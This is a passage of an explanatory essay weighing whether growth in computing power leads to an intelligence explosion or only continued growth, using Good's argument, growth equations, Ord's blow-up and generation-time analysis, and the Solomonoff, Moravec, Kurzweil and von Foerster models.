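# Does ever more computing power lead to an intelligence explosion, or only to continued growth?

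## What exactly is being claimed?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems improve AI. The idea took shape in the early 1960s. Forecasters still disagree about whether such an explosion is coming, and much of the disagreement is about computing power. Some argue that the pursuit of ever more computing power must eventually cause one, because bigger computers produce smarter machines, which then speed up their own improvement. Others reply that computing power has grown for decades without reaching a maximum, and that this growth, however fast, can continue without causing an explosion.

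### Compute, and what it is spent on

In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, and also the stock of hardware that can supply it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the human brain. At the lower rate, a machine would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

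In training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on a very large set of examples. Running the model means using it afterwards. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same amount of compute would let the trained model process about 30 trillion tokens. Extra compute can produce a more capable model if it is used for a larger training run. It can also be used to run more copies of a model, or to let each copy work faster or longer on a problem.

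Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a better algorithm lets a laboratory train an equally good model with half the computation, the laboratory's effective compute has doubled, even if its hardware hasn't changed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies the same kind of formula to running models, where the AI labour available for research equals the compute devoted to it times the AI's computational efficiency. He cautions that growth in this quantity is strictly a labour explosion, meaning more work of the same quality, and that modelling it doesn't show what happens to intelligence.

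### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

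Ord points out that Good left implicit that the process repeats, with the first machine building a second and the second building a third. Good's argument also requires that machines more intelligent than the first are possible, and that the gains do not dwindle from one generation to the next. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but judged it "odds on" that it does not. He said much less about dwindling gains.

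No quantity of computation appears in this inference. The 1965 paper discusses hardware, but almost entirely for the first machine. Good supposed that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the neurons in a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He also thought the machine would probably have to work in parallel on a huge scale, since the brain does. He left the later engineering to the machine itself, writing, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

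He came closest to an argument from compute in a few asides. In the 1965 paper, he guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, spending twice as much would probably produce ultraintelligence. In the 1962 essay, people ask the educated machine to design "a far more economical and larger machine", and a machine too selfish to design its own replacement could improve itself by growing. In these passages, size is one of the things a designer can change, and the designing drives the process.

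In his 1962 essay, Good guessed that the machine would be built in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, which suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but this isn't evidence against his conditional claim about what would follow. His standard for "explosive" was also fairly modest. In a note to the 1962 essay, he defines it as far faster than any science has ever developed before, which requires neither an infinite quantity nor a sudden jump.

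The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among those who took Good most seriously. It suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not solve it. Muehlhauser (2012) defines intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. Extra compute counts as a resource, so a machine that achieves twice as much with twice the hardware is no more intelligent under this definition. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. Only the last two add to physical compute, and Forethought expects the software loop to be automated first.

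### Three things called "the singularity"

Writers on this subject often say "singularity" where Good said "intelligence explosion". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", three of which matter here.

A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which a growth model reaches infinity. Ord uses the word only in this sense, and he is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. People usually believe that such a model could fit well for a while, but that something it leaves out would come to dominate before that date. Sandberg notes that few, if any, writers find infinite progress plausible, and complains that the word's mathematical sense has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

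An intelligence explosion is the process Good described. Hutter describes it as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level, and distinguishes it from what he calls an intelligence singularity, which would be infinite intelligence in finite time.

The remaining sense is a break in human history. It goes back at least to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, about an approaching point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term "singularity", explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Many definitions combine such a break with fast growth, including the one in Thorstad's *Against the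 singularity hypothesis* (2024).

A mathematical singularity and a break in history can each occur without the other. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill climbs steadily towards perfect play, which he scores as 1. If its skill is measured as 1/(1 − score) instead, the number goes to infinity on the day the program becomes perfect. This is a mathematical singularity, even though the program has only become slightly better at chess. Sandberg imagines that human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line from far below. When machines reach the human level, there may well be a break in history without any acceleration.

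### The argument from compute

The compute argument takes Good's loop and attaches it to the growth of hardware. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Compute will keep growing.
2. More compute yields more intelligence.
3. More intelligence speeds up further growth, whether of compute, of software efficiency or of both.
4. The speed-up outruns diminishing returns: each round of improvement helps the next round by more than the next round has become harder.

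Therefore the growth of compute ends in an intelligence explosion.

The best-known version of the claim comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as appealing to a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technology that is supposed to make the Singularity inevitable. (Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so the doubling time never changes.) In Sandberg's summary, Kurzweil makes a stronger claim, that people put more resources into improving computation as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. This rising rate distinguishes his view from that of people who expect only continued growth, since they also believe in a plain exponential.

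If compute grows and more compute yields more intelligence, machines improve at the pace the hardware sets, which is not yet an explosion. Even the claim that more compute yields more intelligence is weak unless it specifies a rate. Vinge described one way the singularity might never come, a pessimistic rule of his own under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under that rule, more compute always helps, but each doubling of the hardware's effectiveness adds the same fixed amount. Hutter adds that a faster machine makes more intelligent decisions only if its algorithm uses the extra calculation well.

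The claim that intelligence speeds up further growth closes the loop, and this part of the argument comes from Good. Whether the loop then produces runaway growth depends on whether this effect outweighs diminishing returns. The loop can exist and still peter out, and Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement, now the usual name for AI that improves AI, deliberately includes cases in which the gains quickly fizzle.

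A defender who claims only that more compute *might* lead to an explosion has to show that all four premises could hold together. To claim that it *must*, the defender has to show that the premises do hold, and that the speed-up stays ahead of diminishing returns, at every stage between the present and a level far above human ability. Someone could also expect an explosion without growth in compute, from software improving on a fixed stock of chips, so refuting the argument from compute would not refute Good.

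### The open-ended view

The lazy argument for the opposing position is that people have predicted dramatic things before, and computers have only kept getting faster. The strong argument is based on the shape of exponential growth.

If compute doubles at regular intervals, its proportional growth rate is constant. On a graph with a logarithmic axis, where each step up is a multiplication by the same factor, this growth is a straight line. On an ordinary graph, the curve appears to turn sharply upwards near its right-hand edge, but the position of that bend depends on how many years the graph covers. Anyone who predicts that progress will break away from the trend at a particular point therefore needs a reason other than the trend itself.

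Someone who holds this view can still be optimistic about AI, since steady growth could also produce machines that far exceed people. They can also accept that computers help to build better computers. Computers have done so for decades, and the measured trend, which has held, already includes whatever help they gave. Yudkowsky (2007) describes a school of thought about the singularity that he calls Accelerating Change, whose strong claim is that technological change follows smooth and typically exponential curves. Its members expect enormous change but no breakaway. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the language of both views when he said that the world was now in the singularity and described the transition as part of one exponential without a single decisive tipping point.

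A defender of the open-ended view can accept three of the four premises. Compute may keep growing, more compute may yield more intelligence, and more intelligence may speed up research. The defender has to reject only the premise that this speed-up outruns diminishing returns. The help each generation gives in building the next must at most offset the added difficulty, even when machines do most of the research. This is as substantial a claim about the future as the one it opposes. A long run of similar doublings is some evidence for it, but people did most of the work during that period.

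### No maximum and no threshold

The everyday case for the open-ended view rests largely on the claim that compute has never reached a maximum, which can mean three different things.

"No maximum yet" describes the growth observed so far. It is true of anything that is still growing, including a curve that will flatten next year.

"No maximum at all" is a much stronger claim about physics, and perhaps about intelligence itself. Sandberg notes that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would grow only with the cube of time, so growth that needs matter and energy cannot stay exponential forever. Intelligence might also have an upper limit of its own. Hutter's simplest example is noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy that extra speed cannot improve.

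"No threshold" means that there is no level of compute or capability beyond which the pattern of growth changes. This does not follow from the absence of a maximum. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy once doubled every 250,000 years, then every 900 years after the coming of agriculture, and now every fifteen. The pattern of growth changed twice, though the economy had not reached a maximum either time.

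The lack of a maximum is a rather weak argument against an intelligence explosion, because an explosion needs room to grow and a ceiling could stop it. But a ceiling would not necessarily prevent one. Ord observes that growth could run away for a time and level off many orders of magnitude above where it began.

The open-ended view requires more than the absence of a threshold. If a quantity's percentage growth rate rises without limit as the quantity grows, the quantity will eventually overtake every exponential, even though it follows the same rule throughout. To rule out a runaway, a defender of continued growth has to show that the percentage rate does not keep rising in this way.

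## When does growth run away, and when does it merely continue?

Supporters of the compute argument and of the open-ended view disagree about how strongly a growing quantity feeds its own growth. One equation captures most of that disagreement:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is its speed of growth. The constant k scales that speed. The growth exponent p measures the feedback, since doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. With p = 1 the speed doubles, with p = 0.5 it rises by only 41 per cent, and with p = 1.5 it nearly triples.

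Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A grows. If p is 1, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises without limit, and growth runs away.

### The date at which the model reaches infinity

To find A at a given time, collect everything containing A on one side and integrate. For any p other than 1, the result is

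A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) − k(p−1)t

where A0 is the starting level. (For p = 1, the solution is A = A0e^(kt).) When p is above 1, the left-hand side is the same as 1/A^(p−1), which shrinks as A grows. The right-hand side falls in a straight line, so it hits zero at a definite moment, and 1/A^(p−1) can only be zero if A is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the date:

t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

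When p is below 1, the straight line slopes upwards and A stays finite at every date. With A0 = 1 and k = 0.5 a year, the three cases look like this:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

For p = 1.5, the formula gives t* = 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years. A reaches 4 after two years, 16 after three and 64 after three and a half. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. After one year, though, the three curves are so close that a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell them apart.

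*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if capability always grows at least as fast as the equation requires, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than t*, the time the formula gives. If capability follows the equation with p at or below 1 and a bounded k, it never reaches infinity.

An exponent only slightly above 1 matters less in practice than the word "infinity" suggests. In the same example, p = 1.01 puts the singularity 200 years away. After 20 years, A would be about 38,000, compared with 22,000 for p = 1 and 14,000 for p = 0.99. Growth over those 20 years would be enormous in all three cases, although only p = 1.01 leads to a singularity.

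### Why exponential growth is so common

Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, so economists call it a knife-edge case. Yet exponential curves turn up often. Ord recalls an explanation from the economist Charles Jones. In Jones's model of research, new ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed number of researchers, knowledge would grow more slowly than an exponential. But the number of researchers grows exponentially, so knowledge does too.

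In the equation, this means that k rises over time. If p is 0.5 and k rises at 10 per cent a year, A eventually grows at about 20 per cent a year. So exponentially growing compute can produce decades of exponential progress even if p is well below 1, which makes the long record of steady doublings rather poor evidence about the strength of the feedback.

AI changes Jones's model because research produces AI systems that can do research themselves. If they do all of it, the exponent p is 1 + λ − β under Ord's formula, in which AI labour equals compute times software efficiency (A). The λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling the number working at once less than doubles what they achieve. The β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β.

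In this model, a larger stock of compute raises k but does not change p. If a singularity is coming, more compute makes it arrive sooner, but no amount of compute can cause one when λ is smaller than β. A defender of the compute argument therefore needs either another feedback loop, in which AI also speeds up the growth of compute, or a reason to think that λ already exceeds β.

### Savings accounts

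Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued in an early 2018 blog post that exponential growth is not in itself an explosion, though some people treat it as one. A savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". According to the post, computing power has grown by 60 per cent a year for several decades, or roughly ten-billion-fold in all. This mattered a great deal but did not fundamentally change human existence, because attempts to turn computing power into things people value, such as health, have sharply diminishing returns.

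This is a good reply to anyone who infers an explosion from the shape of an exponential curve. It is a much weaker reason to expect slow growth, since a constant growth rate can be as high as you like. A quantity that doubles every month is growing exponentially, and it increases about four-thousand-fold a year. Ord similarly argues that if AI sped up research tenfold, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress and many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the curve did not change. Exponential growth could also meet Good's own modest standard for "explosive".

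CITP also moves too quickly from arguing that the growth rate of machine intelligence cannot become infinite to treating all faster-than-exponential growth as impossible. This inference holds for the power law kA^p, because every p above 1 leads to a singularity, but it may not hold for other forms of growth.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Ord replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), which must be positive at every level from A0 upwards. Growth is super-exponential, meaning that A eventually overtakes every exponential, if f(A)/A rises without limit. To find out whether there is also a singularity, he adds up the time that the climb takes. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from A0 to infinity therefore takes

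t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The equation dA/dt = kA log A shows that growth can be super-exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth is super-exponential because f(A)/A is k log A, which rises without limit. But A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Starting from A0 = 2 with k = 0.5 a year, A would be about 168 after four years and about 5 × 10^44 after ten.

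Ord thinks this form could arise in practice. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. Even Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because it avoids infinity. But it lies in a narrow range. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, and Ord concedes that slightly stronger diminishing returns could easily push growth out of that range.

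A curve can also have a singularity and stay small until almost the last moment. If dA/dt = e^A, with time measured in years and A starting at 0, A reaches infinity after one year. One second before that, it is only about 17.

### Feedback takes time

In a differential equation model of growth, every gain feeds back immediately. In AI research, a new system has to help design its successor, and someone has to train and deploy that successor before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and he thinks most earlier models have neglected it.

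In continuous time, the rule dA/dt = A² with A0 = 1 reaches infinity at t = 1. In the stepwise version, each generation adds A² to A, and the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but each step adds a finite amount, and only finitely many steps of equal length fit into any finite period. With a fixed generation time, there can't be a singularity, however large the gains. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

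Ord's Singularity Theorem says exactly when a stepwise process does have one. Two conditions must both hold:

- The generation times, added up over infinitely many loops, come to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains, added up in the same way, come to infinity.

If each loop takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite and the Zeno condition holds. Solomonoff's and Moravec's models of ever faster computers work this way. If instead the first loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the time per loop still shrinks towards zero, but the total is infinite, so there is no date by which infinitely many loops are complete. Getting past the tenth year would take more than 12,000 loops.

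Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a process whose nth loop takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. It grows extremely fast but has no singularity. In a second process, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Although its gains shrink from the start, A reaches infinity after about a century because the loops shorten faster than in the first process.

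In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a differential equation with a delay. If an improvement takes any fixed time, however short, to reach the automated researchers, the singularity disappears. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and an illustrative p of 1.39, the logarithm of A doubles about every six months, so a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain after six months and a trillionfold gain six months later. Their proof assumes that all the AI labour passes through the delay, and they don't claim that it covers a system with a second, instantaneous channel.

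Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for a successor to the lithography that prints today's finest chips, to months for a better way of pretraining a model, to seconds for a change to the software wrapped around a model. He expects the very short loops to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could push the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, growth could still be super-exponential, but a true singularity is out of reach.

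### An explosion in phases

Ord then sketches a course he finds quite plausible. At first, people do all the research and A grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, A grows exponentially again, but at machine speed. Finally, it levels off at one of several possible ceilings.

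A can grow very large without a singularity, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that the first loop takes a year, every loop doubles A, and each loop is 10 per cent shorter than the last. If this continued indefinitely, A would reach infinity after ten years. Now suppose that no loop can take less than a month. Loops reach this minimum length after 24 doublings, a little over nine years in, when A has grown about 17-million-fold. From then on, A doubles every month. At ten years, when the singularity would have occurred, A is still finite but has grown about nine-billion-fold.

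During the middle phase, growth would speed up from one doubling a year to twelve, and most people who worry about an intelligence explosion are worrying about something like this. The open-ended view would still be right that nothing became infinite, and right about the shape of the curve before and after that phase. The sequence depends on Ord's assumption that each loop improves A by a constant proportion. If each loop added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its minimum.

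### The choice of scale

All of this assumes that A can be measured, but intelligence has no agreed unit. CITP uses the example of chess, where a player rated 100 Elo points above another can expect to score about 64 per cent against them. CITP notes that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, the post argues, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. After a time T, it would then have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

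Ord replies that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength, and he sees no clear fact about which of the two measures the real progress of chess programs. The same ambiguity affects CITP's T log T. If intelligence grew as T log T on an Elo-like scale, the underlying strength would grow faster than any exponential.

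So the choice of scale affects whether growth counts as super-exponential much more than it affects whether growth has a singularity. When a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, and Ord's blow-up condition gives the same result for both.

This matters for measuring p. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate p from records of real systems by plotting the speed of improvement against capability on logarithmic axes and taking the slope. They fix one scale for capability and claim that p would stay the same under any strictly monotone rescaling of the losses (error scores) on which that scale is based. That claim is hard to reconcile with the chess case, where p is 1 for strength and 0 for its logarithm.

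Whether growth reaches a singularity can depend on the scale used to measure it, as with Hutter's perfect chess program. Ord gives the example of a system that stops failing. Its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. He calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. He gives a similar warning about the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, based on how long a task takes a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but a system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

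### The doomsday equation

The best-known attempt to fit a singular curve to real data concerned people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In standard models of animal populations, growth slows as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a species that can communicate might do the opposite: a larger population cooperates better, so its percentage growth rate rises. Fitting this idea to the estimates, they arrived at

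N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the calendar year. The growth exponent p works out at about 2.01, and N reaches infinity at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, which they called doomsday. The fit left a margin of about five and a half years either way, so the exact day was something of a joke. It was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out.

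The typical error of the fit was about 7 per cent. The authors estimated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than many demographers' projections, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

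World population fell below von Foerster's curve in the early to middle 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says this happened in about 1993, whereas Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. The disagreement is small, since the formula gives about 5.6 billion for 1994 and the actual population was very close to that. By 2010 the formula gives 11 billion, against an actual population of about 7 billion, and by 2020 it gives 27 billion, against fewer than 8 billion. On the predicted date, November 13, 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

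The slowdown was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the size of the population. For the population to stay on the curve, the rate had to rise from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1994. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, also quoted by UA.News, says the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, only a few years after the paper appeared. Because the population had grown faster than the formula required for a while, the slowdown did not show in the total for three decades.

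Later work also casts doubt on how much of the record was hyperbolic. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the research institute IIASA, told the Austrian press that the model fits exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, a period much shorter than two millennia. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual speeding up, and hyperbolic growth only from around 1700. Its extrapolated singularity falls in 2030. Extended backwards, the original formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

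The hyperbola had a plausible mechanism. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over a million years, and attributed this to the effect of more people on technology. Then birth rates fell to slightly less than half their 1960 level. Tiroler Tageszeitung reports on a recent criticism in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who accepts that von Foerster's mathematics was sound and that von Foerster was right about the acceleration. But Birchenall thinks he mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a timeless law.

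### What a finite record can decide

Under Ord's blow-up condition, even a long and close fit could not have settled the matter, because whether the integral is finite depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, including levels nobody has yet reached. Without strong assumptions about the form of f, no finite set of data can confirm or exclude a singularity, since you can keep f(A) exactly as it is over the observed range and change it above that range to create or remove one.

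Even rising growth rates are not a sign of an explosion. Suppose that some measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite at every date. Ord thinks a measured p above 1 should count as some evidence for an explosion, and a p below 1 as some evidence against. But near the borderline, small differences in p have huge consequences, and measurements of AI are rough.

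A more modest aim is to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues work out how long this would take in a model where improvements arrive at random times. Their conditions strongly favour the observer, who knows the initial pace, knows exactly how large any acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it arrives. They set p at 1.39 and the initial doubling time at roughly four and a half months, and allow a 5 per cent chance of error.

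If each improvement raises A by 1 per cent, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months before the model's singularity. If each improvement doubles A, nine are enough, but they take more than 17 months on average and leave less than two months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough. A real observer, who sees model releases and benchmark scores rather than individual ideas, would presumably do worse.

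Even if we knew that p exceeds 1, we would not know when the singularity would arrive. Using an illustrative spread of values for p, Li and colleagues find that in the cases where growth runs away, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 7 per cent chance that the wait exceeds ten years. The average wait is infinite because the singularity is so far off when p is barely above 1.

Ord concludes that forecasters should look at more than the growth curve, and above all at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests it may be good policy to require the leading AI laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

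## Would faster computers bring still faster computers ever sooner?

The oldest version of the compute argument doesn't need machines to become cleverer than people. It only needs machines that can do the work of the engineers who make computers faster. Hutter calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity, and quotes a short statement of it that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI researchers running on the latest computers take over the work behind the doublings. Their first doubling takes two years, as it always did. After that they run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the infinite series adds up to a finite time:

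2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The researchers needn't be any more intelligent at the end of the four years than at the start, since they have only gained speed. Hutter points out that, oddly, if the argument is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, because computers would come to improve faster than the law's fixed rate.

### Solomonoff's version

Hutter and Ord both trace the argument to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, but the neat series is a later retelling. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a slower trend, in which the cost of computing halves every four years, and wrote down two equations:

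dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, machines included, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI computers. The first equation is bookkeeping: the community grows by as many machine scientists as the money buys. The feedback is in the second, where the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost every four years. Together the equations give

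dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, this behaves like the growth equation with an exponent of 2, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, would buy a machine community equal to the human one. By Solomonoff's figures, c would then reach infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with R = 1.

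He estimated when this would happen. He guessed that in 1985 hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about ten million dollars, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and would cost 100 million in 2025. Someone who then spent ten million dollars a year would reach the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. These dates assumed that somebody had found the software, which he thought depended on a general theory of problem solving. He thought that theory could take anywhere from one to fifty years to develop.

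Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he concluded only that the scientific community would be at least a hundred times larger by the end of those 11 years. His critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its cost had fallen only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more such technologies would be discovered.

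### Moravec's weaker requirement

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a gradual handover of research from people to machines. Each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. If people do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, knowledge grows at a rate of 1 + V, where 1 is the human contribution, and V reaches infinity in a finite time.

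In this model, there is little warning before computer speed becomes infinite. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people do, speed is growing only 10 per cent faster than it did under people alone. Yet if the old doubling time was two years, speed becomes infinite about seven years after that point, and two years after computers contribute as much as people.

Moravec thought that V = e^W, where V is computing power and W is knowledge, was "surely too optimistic", because a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He then tried weaker assumptions. If V grows only as the square of W, there is still a singularity. He thought V could grow this way if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. If V grows only in proportion to W,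 computing power grows exponentially over time, without a singularity.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same dividing line between these cases as Ord's blow-up condition. As Ord restates it for generations of computers, there is a singularity if the nth generation is faster than the first by a factor of more than about n × log n × log(log n), and so on through further logarithms. This is much slower growth than doubling with every generation. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of research, the first takes two years, and the nth is n² times as fast as the first. The second generation then takes six months and the third less than three, and the total comes to about 3.3 years. That is sooner than with doublings, because the squares are ahead of the doublings for the first few steps. If the nth generation is only n times as fast,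 however, the research times shorten as slowly as in Ord's 1/n example, and the total has no limit.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil (2001) claimed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that growth in computer speed per dollar was already accelerating. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and the points curved upwards even on a logarithmic axis. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

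His explanation has two feedback loops. In the first, people use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, which gives exponential growth. In the second, rising investment in ever cheaper computing makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and computing to keep accelerating.

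Kurzweil expected double-exponential growth rather than infinite growth. He preferred the A log A equation and wrote in 2001 that growth rates would "remain finite". Double-exponential growth is much gentler than Solomonoff's kind because its doubling time halves after every fixed number of years and so never reaches zero. In the series that adds up to four years, the doubling time halves after every doubling, so the halvings come faster and faster.

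The evidence for even this gentler acceleration is shaky. Solomonoff assumed that in 1985 the cost of computing was halving every four years, at least twice as long as the doubling time on Kurzweil's chart for that period. Hutter calls Kurzweil a master of exponential, double-exponential and singular plots, and repeats the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's warning about how people select the data for such plots.

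### What it took to keep Moore's law going

All these models make assumptions about how much work an improvement takes. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns and difficulty coordinating ever more computers and people. Another list member objected, more seriously, that people who wrote such equations were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

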